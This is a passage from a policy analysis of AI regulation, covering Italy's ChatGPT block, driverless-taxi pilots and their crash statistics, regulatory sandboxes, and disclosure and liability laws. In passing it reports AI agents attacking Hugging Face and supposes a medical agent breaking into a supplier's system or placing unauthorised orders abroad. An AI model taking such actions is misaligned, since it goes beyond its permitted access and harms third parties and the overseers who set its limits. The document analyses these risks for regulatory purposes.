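The bans in Europe, California, Illinois and San Francisco are binding law, but the best-known agreement between the United States and China on a forbidden use of AI is only a declaration. When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they affirmed that humans need to keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

The statement doesn't define human control or provide for inspections or penalties. Either government could abandon it without breaking a treaty. It also allows AI to influence the decision indirectly. For example, a warning system could predict that missiles will land in ten minutes and recommend a response. The president would still decide, but would have almost no time to check whether the system was right. California's human reviewers could have the same problem if a manager expects 200 decisions in a morning.

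The statement still has some value. Neither country wants a software fault to start a nuclear war, so both have reason to comply even without inspections. The statement could also be a starting point for specific rules, such as requiring two people to confirm a warning using sensors that don't depend on the AI system.

### Italy's block on ChatGPT

There is little direct evidence on what happens when a government suddenly blocks an AI product. Some comes from Italy, where the data protection authority ordered a block on ChatGPT in 2023 over privacy concerns. The block began on 1 April, and OpenAI restored the service on 28 April after making changes.

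In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) used the block as a natural experiment, in which an outside event assigns people to groups. They compared 1,786 people in Italy who used GitHub, a site where programmers share code, with 6,407 in Austria and France. They measured how each group's output changed after the block began, then subtracted the change in Austria and France from the change in Italy. This removes the effect of anything that affected all three countries equally.

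They report that the output of Italian developers fell by around 50% in the first two working days. Output here means the chance that a developer published a software release on a given day, and the figure covers only users who listed an employer or other organisation on their profile. The average chance was 2.4%, and the block reduced it by about 1.2 percentage points. With a standard error of 0.5 points, the true fall could plausibly be anything from about a tenth to nine-tenths of the average. There was no significant change in broader measures of coding activity or among users who listed no organisation.

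The effect was gone within days, and Kreitmeir and Raschky found no significant difference between Italy and the other countries over the next three working days in the sample. They think developers lost time looking for ways around the block and then went back to work. On the first working day, the share of Italian Google searches about VPNs, which can hide a user's location, was 52 percentage points higher on the study's scale than it would otherwise have been. The number of people using Tor bridges, which disguise a connection more thoroughly, rose by 9 to 10% over the week.

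This explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not observe whether the developers who stopped publishing releases were the ones who installed VPNs. *Beyond Code* (2025) notes that searches for VPNs fell back after the block ended, but those searches also came from the whole Italian population. Developers could also still use GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that used OpenAI's technology, according to *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024). That study, of over 36,000 users, found that less experienced developers briefly produced more and better code during the block, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. So the first result is not a general estimate of how a ban affects productivity.

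Italy blocked ChatGPT for everyone, whereas a sectoral ban forbids one use of many services. An Illinois therapist who secretly used a VPN to reach a banned tool would still risk a fine and complaints from patients, while a teenager seeking advice at home faces neither risk. The Italian evidence therefore applies best to bans that depend on stopping individuals from reaching a website, and much less to bans on employers, hospitals or the police. ChatGPT was also only four months old when Italy blocked it, and a block would probably disrupt far more work now.

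### What a ban buys and what it misses

The main attraction of a sectoral ban is that people know what is forbidden. A worker in Europe doesn't have to prove that an emotion-reading camera harmed her, or wait for an expert to assess its error rate. That matters most for rights that money cannot easily restore, such as those of someone whose fake intimate images have already spread online. A ban on one use is also easy to reverse, because nobody has to rebuild a data centre or retrain a model.

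A clear ban can still do more harm than good. If a ban on AI diagnosis prevented 1,000 wrong diagnoses a year but also 3,000 correct ones that doctors would have missed, patients would probably be worse off. Requiring a doctor to check each result might keep most of the benefit, if the doctor had time to disagree. A legislature could also add a sunset clause to each ban, in case better evidence shows the use is safe.

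Sectoral bans are weakest against dangers that come from a model's general abilities, such as Hygeia's knowledge of pathogens. Adding "making biological weapons" to a list of forbidden uses would not help much, since anyone attempting that is already committing a serious crime. The new EU bans on sexual material suggest a better approach because they make the company responsible for what its general-purpose system can foreseeably do. A similar rule could forbid companies from offering a model that readily gives amateurs usable pathogen recipes. But checking compliance would be much harder and far more dangerous than checking an image filter, because a regulator would have to test whether the recipes work instead of just looking at images.

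## Geofenced pilots

A geofenced pilot lets a company run an AI system, such as a driverless taxi service, in a limited area and under stated conditions while a regulator watches what happens. The pilot may also relax other rules for the company. Driverless taxis are the best-documented example, because the cars have covered hundreds of millions of miles and American companies must report their crashes.

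### What a pilot permit specifies

A system's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which it is designed to work. For a self-driving taxi, this might be the mapped streets of one city, at up to 45 miles an hour, by day or night, but not in snow. If Hygeia ran as a pilot in three hospitals, its domain might be adult lung scans from two types of scanner.

A pilot also needs a fallback for when the system leaves its domain or fails. A taxi can reject trips across the boundary, but fog may form during a journey, so the car has to find a safe place to stop and contact staff. Hygeia's fallback would be to pass the scan to a radiologist. But while a car can get its position from satellites, Hygeia might not detect that a scan came from a child, so the hospital's ordinary software should check the patient's age before passing the image to the model.

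The regulator uses incident reports to decide whether to expand the pilot or stop it. Since 2021 the federal road safety agency has required companies to report crashes in which automation was on within 30 seconds of the impact. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, had to reduce 1,692 of these records to 977 separate incidents before analysing them. No national rule requires companies to report how many miles they drive, and a crash count means little without that figure. Waymo, the largest American operator, publishes its mileage voluntarily, but its competitors publish little or nothing, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates per mile.

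### California's permits

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues permits for three stages: testing with a driver in the seat, testing without one, and commercial deployment. Under rules from April 2026, a company must complete 50,000 miles at each testing stage and submit a safety case (Fredly, 2026, *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*). The DMV requires these miles to be "throughout the intended operational design domain", so a company that plans to operate downtown cannot do all its testing in quiet suburbs.

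A company must apply again to expand its operations. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) lists seven kinds of change that require a permit modification, including a change in the days of operation. A taxi company also needs approval from the California Public Utilities Commission. *Waymo Receives Approval to Expand Future Service to Entire Bay Area* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that in 2025 the DMV approved Waymo's plan to serve the whole San Francisco Bay Area and much of Southern California, and the commission approved it in August 2026.

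The new rules let the DMV impose penalties short of suspension. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* explains that the department can limit a company's fleet size, locations or speed, or the weather its cars may run in. Companies must also report their mileage, which fills the gap in the federal data for California. They must answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds, and local officials can electronically fence off the scene of an emergency, according to Used Car News' *State DMV Adopts Autonomous Vehicle Regs*.

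### Waymo's safety record

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023. By September 2026 it served 14 cities with more than 4,000 vehicles, according to RTTNews' *Waymo Expands Robotaxi Service To Denver, San Diego And Tampa* (2026).

Kusano and colleagues (2025), who work for Waymo, wrote the newest peer-reviewed crash comparison that the company cites on its safety page. It covers 56.7 million miles without a human driver. It compares Waymo's crash rates with those of everyone who drives on similar streets in the same cities, adjusting for injury crashes that people never report. They found 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections. Outsiders can check the crash counts against federal records, but the company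 supplied the mileage and chose the comparison group.

Teoh and colleagues provide a more independent check. They work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, but they also relied on Waymo's mileage figures, and their paper has not yet been peer reviewed. They read each crash report from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police. They found 64 such crashes over about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers.

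| City | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| Los Angeles | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| San Francisco | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Austin | 3.60 | 3.48 | +3% |
| All four | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |

The Austin result is based on two crashes in roughly 560,000 miles, so the true rate could plausibly have been from 0.4 to 13 crashes per million miles. By June 2026 Waymo had driven 21 million miles in Austin, and it reports 84% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had.

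The San Francisco results are harder to interpret. Waymo claims 90% fewer injury crashes there, while Teoh and colleagues' rates imply about 76% fewer. Waymo puts the human rate at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, and Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.27. The allowance for unreported crashes explains a factor of about 1.5 in that difference. Most of the rest probably arises because Waymo weights its benchmark towards the parts of the city where its taxis drive most, which are often busier. Both choices are defensible, but a regulator should settle the benchmark before a pilot starts, when nobody knows which one will make the company look safer.

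Nearly half the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes had nobody inside, which lowers the number of people who could be hurt. Waymo replies that airbags inflate whether or not a car is occupied, and that crashes with an airbag deployment are down by 82%. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Gets Scientific* (2026) argues that Waymo should compare its cars with newer ones that have modern safety features. An insurance study with the reinsurer Swiss Re made that comparison over 25.3 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo still had 90% fewer injury claims than the newer cars. It seems safe to conclude that Waymo's taxis crash much less often than people do on these streets, although the exact percentage varies between studies.

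### The Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her too, and stopped. Its software then misread the collision as a side impact and pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet. Pulling over is a sensible fallback after a minor collision with another car, but Teoh and colleagues think that in this case it probably injured her further.

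The state had approved round-the-clock paid service for both Cruise and Waymo across San Francisco less than two months earlier. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits. It said the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information by showing officials a video that ended before the dragging. Cruise disputed this account, although in 2024 it admitted giving federal investigators a false report. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business that December.

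There may have been earlier signs. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) found that Cruise's driverless cars had crashed more often per mile in San Francisco than Waymo's, though the Cruise data covered well under a million miles. Minor crashes are common enough to reveal a weaker system early, if someone outside the company counts them. Regulators would also do better to get sensor recordings directly after a serious crash than to rely on a video the company selects.

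### Wuhan in 2026

Baidu, a Chinese technology company, runs driverless taxis called Apollo Go in more than a dozen cities, and Wuhan is one of its main pilot areas. On 31 March 2026 more than 100 of the taxis stopped in Wuhan's streets, and local police suspected a system fault, according to The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*. *우한 로보택시 집단 정지 사태*, a Korean report by 김 (2026), adds that some passengers were stuck in the cars for a long time, emergency call buttons failed in some cars, and there were rear-end collisions. Stopping is usually the safest response when a driverless taxi malfunctions, but not on an elevated road where a hundred others have stopped too.

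The Straits Times article, citing unnamed sources, reports that regulators suspended Baidu's service in Wuhan and stopped issuing new driverless licences to any company. Reuters could not verify this, according to its article *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage, Bloomberg News reports*. Other operators kept their existing taxis running. San Vicente's *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis après les incidents* (2026) reports that permits were available again by late July. By then, the company Momenta had a new licence to test in Shenzhen, according to Tessier's *Robotaxis en Chine* (2026).

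California took Cruise off the road and let Waymo continue, whereas the Chinese freeze held back every company's expansion because of one company's fault. A general freeze is reasonable for a few weeks, while nobody knows whether other fleets have the same weakness, but after that it mostly penalises the firms that didn't fail. The Chinese ministries involved did not answer reporters' questions, so outsiders had little way of knowing what evidence was needed to lift the freeze.

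### What miles without a death can prove

Suppose a car has the same small chance *r* of a fatal crash in every mile. The chance that it drives *n* miles without one is (1 − *r*)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−*rn*). When *rn* equals 3, that chance is about 5%. After *n* miles without a death, the 95% upper bound on a fleet's death rate is therefore about 3/*n*, the same limit as in Hygeia's certification tests. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

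*The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports a 2016 calculation by RAND, an American research institute, that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they are as safe as human drivers. That distance is 3 divided by the American death rate in 2013, which was about 1.09 per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover it. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) cites a RAND figure of 5 billion miles for demonstrating a 20% improvement on human drivers, but criticises the statistical method behind such figures as inaccurate when crashes are few.

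Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles by the end of June 2026 and has almost certainly passed 275 million since, but that distance would be enough only if there had been no deaths. In January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco ran into a row of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed someone. This death counts because Waymo's comparisons include crashes regardless of fault. One death raises the upper bound on the death rate from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, where *n* is the number of miles driven, and raises the distance needed to about 435 million miles. Waymo says it doesn't yet have enough miles to test its effect on deaths separately.

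By the same rule, if a car finishes California's 100,000 test miles without a crash, the upper bound on its crash rate is 30 per million miles, about seven times the human rate in Teoh and colleagues' study. The permit test can therefore rule out only very bad systems, and most of the evidence has to come from the public service that follows.

The rule also assumes that the system stays the same and that failures are independent. Waymo pools miles from many software versions because each version alone would have too few. And taxis that run the same software can fail together, as they did in Wuhan, so 100 of them can't be counted as 100 independent drivers.

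Small pilots are nearly useless for measuring the risk of rare disasters. If three hospitals use Hygeia for a year without a disaster, the upper bound on the rate is still one disaster per hospital per year. That would allow for 5,000 disasters a year once 5,000 hospitals had the model. Nobody would believe a figure that high, but the reasons for rejecting it have to come from outside the pilot. Showing that the rate was below one in 10,000 hospital-years would take 30,000 hospital-years without a disaster.

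With cars, researchers can partly get around this by counting injuries, which are far more common than deaths and tend to have similar causes. Waymo also simulated past fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, with its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. For Hygeia, the equivalent of an injury would be partial help with a pathogen, but nobody knows how many epidemics would follow from a given number of those cases. Red-team tests give better evidence about that danger than a hospital pilot, where hardly anyone will be trying to start an epidemic.

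### Boundaries for software

Companies already release software in some countries before others, usually by checking a customer's internet address, phone number or billing details. These checks are weak because people outside the area can use a VPN, as many Italians seem to have done during the ChatGPT block, or buy access from a customer inside it. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality when the US government restricted Fable 5.

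A hospital pilot can do better if the company accepts requests only from computers on the hospitals' own networks and staff log in with a physical security key. That is manageable for 300 doctors, but with 300,000 users some will lend or lose their keys. The boundary would also fail if someone stole or published Hygeia's weights, because anyone with a copy could run the model without logging in.

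Even perfect verification only limits who uses the system. A taxi that stays in San Francisco can only injure people there, but software can harm people far from its user. If a doctor in the pilot hospital asked Hygeia to find a supplier for a rare drug, an agent with internet access could place orders abroad or break into a supplier's system. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face even though every authorised user was inside OpenAI.

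A boundary on effects has to restrict what the model can do. Hygeia might begin with permission only to read patient records. If that went well, it could draft prescriptions for a doctor to sign, and later send routine orders to an approved list of pharmacies. Each new tool would need its own tests and application, like a new district for a taxi. The regulator should not assume that good behaviour with one tool predicts good behaviour with the next. If an agent has only ever used 20 approved websites, there is no evidence of how it would behave on the rest of the web.

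Information can still leave the pilot area. If a staff member persuades Hygeia to describe how to make a pathogen, they can write down the instructions and take them elsewhere, and an epidemic would spread beyond the city. A geofenced pilot gives little protection against this danger beyond keeping the number of users small.

### Residents and the next city

People who book a driverless taxi accept some risk in return for the ride, but the taxis also endanger people who haven't booked one, such as the woman whom a Cruise taxi dragged. In August 2023, San Francisco officials opposed the expansion of driverless taxi service, but the state had authority over the decision and approved the expansion.

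The best reply is that bystanders have gained too. By Waymo's count, its taxis had been in seven crashes that injured pedestrians by June 2026, and human drivers would have been in about 93. Delaying a safer driver also leads to more deaths. But nobody had that evidence when the pilots began, and Cruise had the same approval as Waymo to drive on the same streets. Giving every city a veto would let a few councils block a technology that helps most people, so local opposition alone should not decide the matter. Residents have a fair claim to a small initial fleet, public crash data, prompt compensation, and a crash rate, fixed in advance, at which the pilot stops. These measures would not address the concern of Wuhan residents who protested in 2024 because they feared that taxi drivers would lose their jobs.

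Success in one city is also imperfect evidence of success in another. Waymo's published comparison covers only five of its 14 markets, and none of those five gets much snow. In September 2026 the company opened in Denver, which does, and RTTNews reports that it is initially using only its newer minivans there. Waymo's record is a good reason to expect its cars to handle Denver's junctions and pedestrians well, but it provides very little evidence of how they will handle ice.

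California has a sensible rule for this problem, though only for heavy trucks. According to CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking*, companies can count up to 400,000 test miles driven elsewhere if the conditions were comparable and they submit equivalent safety data. A health regulator could treat Hygeia's pilot the same way. Results from three city teaching hospitals might count in full at a fourth, but a rural clinic with an older scanner and no radiologist to catch mistakes would need its own trial.

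## Regulatory sandboxes

A regulatory sandbox is a supervised, time-limited programme in which a firm tests a product with a regulator's guidance or with some rules relaxed. For example, a firm that needs a separate trial for each kind of hospital may want a regulator's help designing those trials. A test may be confined to one area, as in a geofenced pilot, or run entirely on stored data.

In programming, a sandbox is an isolated computing environment where software can run without touching other systems. A regulatory sandbox doesn't isolate a product in this way, so the product may have real customers and injure them. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (Ahern, 2025) cites a study that found some confusion among companies about what the term means in the AI Act.

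### A firm's route through a sandbox

Suppose a start-up builds software on Hygeia to rank emergency patients by urgency, a high-risk use under the AI Act. It applies to the national authority for a sandbox place. The authority must answer within three months and normally charge small firms nothing, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 58*. The start-up may well be turned down. Spain, the first EU country with a working AI sandbox, accepted 12 of 44 applicants in its first round. Innovation or technical complexity made up 20% of the score, although regulators have no particular skill at predicting which innovations will succeed.

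If the start-up gets in, it agrees a sandbox plan with the authority, covering aims, timetable, methods and safeguards. The plan might begin with 5,000 old cases with known outcomes. If the software marks at least 98% of the heart attacks as urgent, the test moves to two hospitals, where nurses still make the decisions. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Balancing Innovation and Oversight* reports that a cohort usually has four to 20 organisations and a test usually lasts three months to two years. The authority advises the firm throughout, and can suspend or end the test if nobody can reduce a serious risk.

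The start-up leaves the sandbox with an exit report on what it did and what the authority learnt. The ordinary rules then apply again, so it still has to complete a conformity assessment before selling the software.

### Guidance and waivers

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority opened the first regulatory sandbox for financial technology firms in 2016. Ahern traces the idea to Mark Walport, then the government's chief scientific adviser, who modelled it on clinical trials.

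In a guidance sandbox, the firm obeys every rule and the regulator explains how the rules apply, while in a waiver sandbox the regulator suspends a rule for the length of the test. For example, a law might require a nurse to assess each emergency patient before anyone ranks them by urgency. A start-up that makes ranking software could use a guidance sandbox to find out whether a nurse glancing at a screen counts as an assessment. In a waiver sandbox, the software could rank patients first, and the regulator could find out whether the nurse's assessment was preventing any deaths. Only the waiver tests the rule itself, but it puts patients at risk if the rule was protecting them.

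### Europe

The 2026 amendments gave EU member states until 2 August 2027, a year longer than before, to have at least one AI sandbox running (Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026)). Countries may share one. In June 2025 Ahern found that only Spain's was operating, while five countries were preparing theirs, four had said they intended to set one up and 16 had no detailed public plans. The count omits Greece. *AI regulatory sandboxes* (Marcelin, 2026) still used those figures in April 2026, but they are old enough that several more countries may be ready by now.

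The EU scheme mostly gives guidance, but the guidance has some legal force. Ahern thinks the AI Act probably still applies inside a sandbox, but according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*, authorities may not fine a firm for breaching the Act if it keeps to its plan and follows their guidance in good faith. The protection extends to other laws if the authorities responsible for them helped to supervise the test and gave guidance. The firm remains liable for damage to third parties. If the triage software sent a man with a heart attack to the back of the queue, his family could sue, even if the regulator could not fine the firm. Ahern suggests making insurance compulsory for participants, which seems sensible, since a start-up may be unable to pay damages.

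Article 59 lets some public-interest projects reuse personal data inside a sandbox, under conditions that Ahern expects many firms to find burdensome. Articles 60 and 61 allow real-world tests of high-risk systems outside a sandbox, generally with the informed consent of the people involved. These tests can last six months, with an extension of at most six more. Articles 62 and 63 offer smaller firms priority access to sandboxes and simpler paperwork.

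### Britain

In October 2025, the British government proposed a waiver sandbox called the AI Growth Lab. Its consultation described a "supervised and time-limited space to modify or disapply certain regulatory requirements" (quoted in Penketh, 2026, *BCS’ response to the AI Growth Lab consultation*). Either the government or individual regulators would run it, according to RPC's *UK proposes AI Growth Lab*. Raconteur reports that participants would need licences and would face penalties for breaking their terms.

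The government launched a much milder programme in June 2026, with applications due to open later that summer. The Ministry of Justice's *Advisory AI Growth Lab to support responsible AI adoption in legal services* (2026) describes how four regulators help law firms and software companies to test AI products. Taking part does not amount to approval, and all legal requirements still apply, so liability is unchanged. The waivers need an act of Parliament. In July the government announced a Regulating for Growth Bill with new sandbox powers, using uncrewed ships as its example (Department for Business & Trade's *UK to become world’s fastest market to commercialise innovation with regulatory shake-up*).

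### The United States

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can exempt a firm from state rules for up to two years, cap its fines, or give it time to fix a breach before any penalty. In January 2026 the state announced that the company Doctronic could use AI to renew prescriptions for about 190 common medicines without a doctor approving each one. Doctors would first review 250 renewals in each class of medicine. A run of 250 renewals without a serious mistake would show only that the rate of such mistakes was probably below 1.2%, by the rule of three. Most of the evidence about safety therefore has to come from monitoring after doctors stop reviewing every renewal.

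Texas has had a similar programme since January 2026. Its Department of Information Resources can admit a firm for up to 36 months, or longer for good cause. During that time, the state may not punish the firm for breaking a waived rule. The department cannot waive the bans in the same law, such as the one on building AI to encourage self-harm. Neither state can waive federal law or the law of another state, so a firm with a Utah waiver could still face a penalty in California.

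Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act, introduced in September 2025, would let companies seek waivers from federal regulations. A company would apply to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, and the agency responsible for the rule would have 90 days to object. If the agency missed the deadline, the office could presume it had no objection. The office's director could also overrule a refusal. If the FDA declined to exempt Hygeia from a rule on medical devices, a White House official with far fewer medical reviewers could grant the exemption anyway. Each waiver would last two years and could be renewed for up to ten years in total, long enough for a company to build its whole business on an exemption. The bill will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

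| Scheme | Who may waive what | Longest waiver | Who is liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU sandboxes | No general power to waive; firms acting in good faith are safe from some fines | None | The firm, for damage to third parties |
| UK advisory Growth Lab | Nobody | None | The firm, as usual |
| Utah | Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, for state rules | Two years | The firm, though the state may cap fines |
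| Texas | Department of Information Resources, for state rules except the AI law's own bans | 36 months, extendable | The firm, but without state penalties under waived rules |
| SANDBOX Act (proposed) | Federal agencies, which the White House could overrule | Ten years, with renewals | The firm, for damage to consumers |

### What the evidence shows

The best-known study of any sandbox, *Regulatory sandboxes and fintech funding* (Cornelli et al., 2024), examined fundraising rather than safety. It compared firms that entered the FCA's sandbox with firms that did not. Entrants raised about 15% more capital afterwards, and their probability of raising any capital rose by about 50%.

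The FCA chose the entrants, though, and was looking for promising firms. Suppose the firms it admits would have had a 45% chance of finding investors anyway, while the firms outside have a 30% chance. The admitted firms will be 50% more likely to raise money even if the sandbox does nothing for them. Cornelli and colleagues tried to address this by also comparing firms that entered earlier with firms that entered later, since the FCA had selected both. This comparison is fairer, but a firm may apply just when it is getting ready to look for investors, so the timing of entry may not be random either. Ahern describes the finding as a positive correlation, which seems about right.

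Even if the sandbox caused the extra funding, it might have done so by making the firms look officially approved. Ahern also cites a World Bank review in which policymakers reported mixed results on whether sandboxes had increased competition. The review noted that sandboxes take a lot of staff time and help only the firms inside them, while an ordinary advice service can reach many more.

AI sandboxes have so far produced guidance and one law. France's data protection authority worked with France Travail, the public employment service, on a generative AI tool for jobseekers. The authority then recommended standard prompts that ask users for as little personal data as possible, and filters for sensitive terms. Spain's AI agency published compliance guidelines in December 2025 that drew on its sandbox's first cohort. Utah's sandbox spent its first half-year on mental health, which led to a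 law on mental-health chatbots. These results are useful to other firms too, but nobody knows whether the participants' systems harm fewer people than comparable systems outside the sandboxes.

A regulator could measure a sandbox's effect by choosing participants by lottery from the qualified applicants. If 24 of Spain's 44 applicants had met the standard, Spain could have admitted 12 at random and followed all 24. With 12 firms in each group, the regulator could detect only a very large effect, but if 27 countries did the same, their combined groups would have 324 firms each.

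### Shopping for a lenient regulator

A firm that can choose among the EU's 27 sandboxes may choose the least demanding, a practice called sandbox arbitrage. Marcelin warns that some authorities will have fewer resources than others, and Ahern adds that a reputation for an easy process could attract applicants. The choice of country matters more because participation in any national sandbox is supposed to have the same legal effects throughout the EU. In the United States, a lenient state can waive only its own rules.

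Some competition between authorities may be healthy, if firms are choosing the one that answers fastest or understands the technology best. A sandbox can't approve a product, so a lenient one matters less when an outside assessor checks the product later. That safeguard is weaker for the many high-risk systems whose makers assess themselves. Firms that follow an authority's guidance are also protected from fines, even if the guidance is poor. The Commission is meant to prevent large differences between authorities through common rules. It published a draft in December 2025, and the rules were still a draft in March 2026, according to comments from the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS (2026)).

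### Secrecy, approval and closeness

Firms have reason to avoid sandboxes because they might have to show trade secrets to officials who also deal with their competitors, or reveal that their product is far from compliant. Spain addressed the first concern by promising permanent confidentiality. But secrecy limits what others can learn, and under Article 57 an exit report becomes public only if both the firm and the authority agree. As a reasonable compromise, authorities could publish the tests, failures and remedies but not the code.

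Completing a sandbox also doesn't give a firm a presumption of conformity, under which authorities treat a product as compliant unless someone shows otherwise. Firms can get that presumption by following the EU's official technical standards, once those exist, so a large company with good lawyers may see a sandbox as an unnecessary step. Some scholars want exit reports to carry the same presumption, to avoid repeating work. The objection is that firms would then use the sandbox for "risk-washing", passing off a short supervised test as proof of safety. This objection seems stronger than the argument for the change, because the officials who spent a year helping a firm would in effect be judging their own work. Article 58 offers a better way to save time, since it encourages sandboxes to involve outside assessors. An assessor who has watched the triage software's tests would not need to run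 all of them again.

Working with a firm for a year can also make a regulator sympathetic to it. The EU's rules add to this risk by requiring authorities to use their discretion "with the objective of supporting innovation". Supporters can fairly reply that regulators have to learn from somebody, and that officials who have never seen a system working will write bad rules for it. An authority could keep most of that benefit while limiting the risk by giving enforcement to staff who had no part in the sandbox, and by deciding before a test begins what conditions would stop it.

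### Why frontier models fit poorly

Sandboxes suit products that are almost ready for sale and have a known purpose. The triage software qualifies because a plan can list what it should do and how doctors will recognise a mistake. Hygeia itself has too many uses for a plan of reasonable length to cover. Cohort size is also a problem. As in a geofenced pilot, a few hundred users would reveal little about misuse. A cohort of four frontier developers could include most of the leading companies, leaving the regulator few others to learn from.

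Sandboxes are also slow compared with frontier AI development. The EU allows up to three months to answer an application, which is longer than the roughly nine weeks between Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview and the public release of Fable 5. The developer would probably replace a model before a one-year test ended.

A frontier developer may have little reason to apply to a sandbox. American federal law doesn't require approval before a general-purpose model's release, so a sandbox has no such requirement to waive. A waiver is valuable only when the ordinary rules are strict, as they would be under certification. In Europe, the AI Office may now open its own sandbox, which could cover systems that a company builds on its own model, such as a Hygeia chatbot. But the office must give priority to small and medium-sized firms, and the Commission's draft would admit only systems not yet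 on the market or undergoing significant changes, according to CADE's *The European Commission launches consultation on draft rules for AI regulatory sandboxes*.

Singapore's approach transfers better to frontier models, because its Generative AI Evaluation Sandbox develops tests instead of preparing one product for sale. Model developers, companies that use the models and outside testers work on a shared catalogue of evaluations. A second programme, from July 2025, covers AI agents and risks such as prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material an agent will read. A regulator that later had to certify Hygeia would need these tests and staff who had used them.

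Ordinary sandboxes could also help expose faults in the models behind the products. If five countries tested different medical products built on Hygeia and all found the same error in children's drug doses, the fault would probably lie in Hygeia. The EU requires authorities to report incidents and lessons to the AI Office only once a year, which is too slow for such a fault. Authorities could send these findings to the AI Office and Hygeia's developer within days, so that hospitals that had never joined a sandbox would also benefit from the correction.

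## Disclosure, audit and liability without prior approval

Under a regime of disclosure, audit and liability, a large developer may build and release a model without prior approval, but it must publish its safety plans, report serious incidents, submit to audits and pay for the harm it causes. The required reports let a regulator learn about a model's faults without running a sandbox. California, New York, Illinois and the EU have each adopted some of these duties.

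### How the duties act before anyone is hurt

A published plan makes it harder for a company to lower its standards quietly. California's SB 53 requires each large developer to write, publish and comply with a plan for managing catastrophic risks (Public.law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*). Suppose Hygeia's developer promises in its plan not to release any model that helps amateurs past a certain step in making a pathogen, and tests then show that Hygeia does. Releasing it would break the law as well as a promise, so the safety staff would have a much better argument against release.

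The company writes the plan, though, and can rewrite it. New York and Illinois give developers 30 days to publish a material change and their reasons for it. Hygeia's developer could therefore weaken the threshold, release the model and explain the change four weeks later. Legislators could prevent this by requiring developers to publish a change before it takes effect.

Incident reports should let officials warn other developers about a fault before it causes harm elsewhere. Audits give managers a reason to keep to the plan, since somebody may read the test logs. Liability gives the developer a financial reason to prevent harm. If the developer expects to pay for every wrong dose Hygeia recommends, it can save money by improving the dosing check before any patient is hurt.

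Staff may know about a problem before any auditor does. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) forbids retaliation against safety staff who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel and monthly updates on any investigation. An engineer outside the safety team has to rely on the state's ordinary whistleblower law.

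### Five sets of rules

The three state laws are similar, and all of them impose their full duties only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. McGuireWoods (2025) gives this figure for California. The last row of the table shows a federal proposal.

| Law | Threshold for the full duties | Main duties | Maximum penalty | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations and over $500 million in revenue | Safety plan, report on each new model, incident reports within 15 days | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
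| New York, RAISE Act | The same | The same, but incident reports within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | In force from January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | The same | As in New York, plus a yearly independent audit | As in New York | In force from January 2027; plans and audits from January 2028 |
| EU AI Act | Generally 10²⁵ operations, whatever the revenue | Evaluation, risk reduction, cybersecurity, incident reports without undue delay | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |
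| Great American AI Act (draft) | 10²⁶ operations and over $500 million in revenue | Safety plan, report on each new model, incident reports within 15 days, audits every six months | $1 million per violation per day | Not enacted |

New York's final law is considerably weaker than the version that legislators passed in June 2025. That version would have prohibited the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final text also omits the third-party audits and whistleblower protections in earlier drafts. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is now mostly a disclosure law, although a new office in the Department of Financial Services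 may add reporting requirements.

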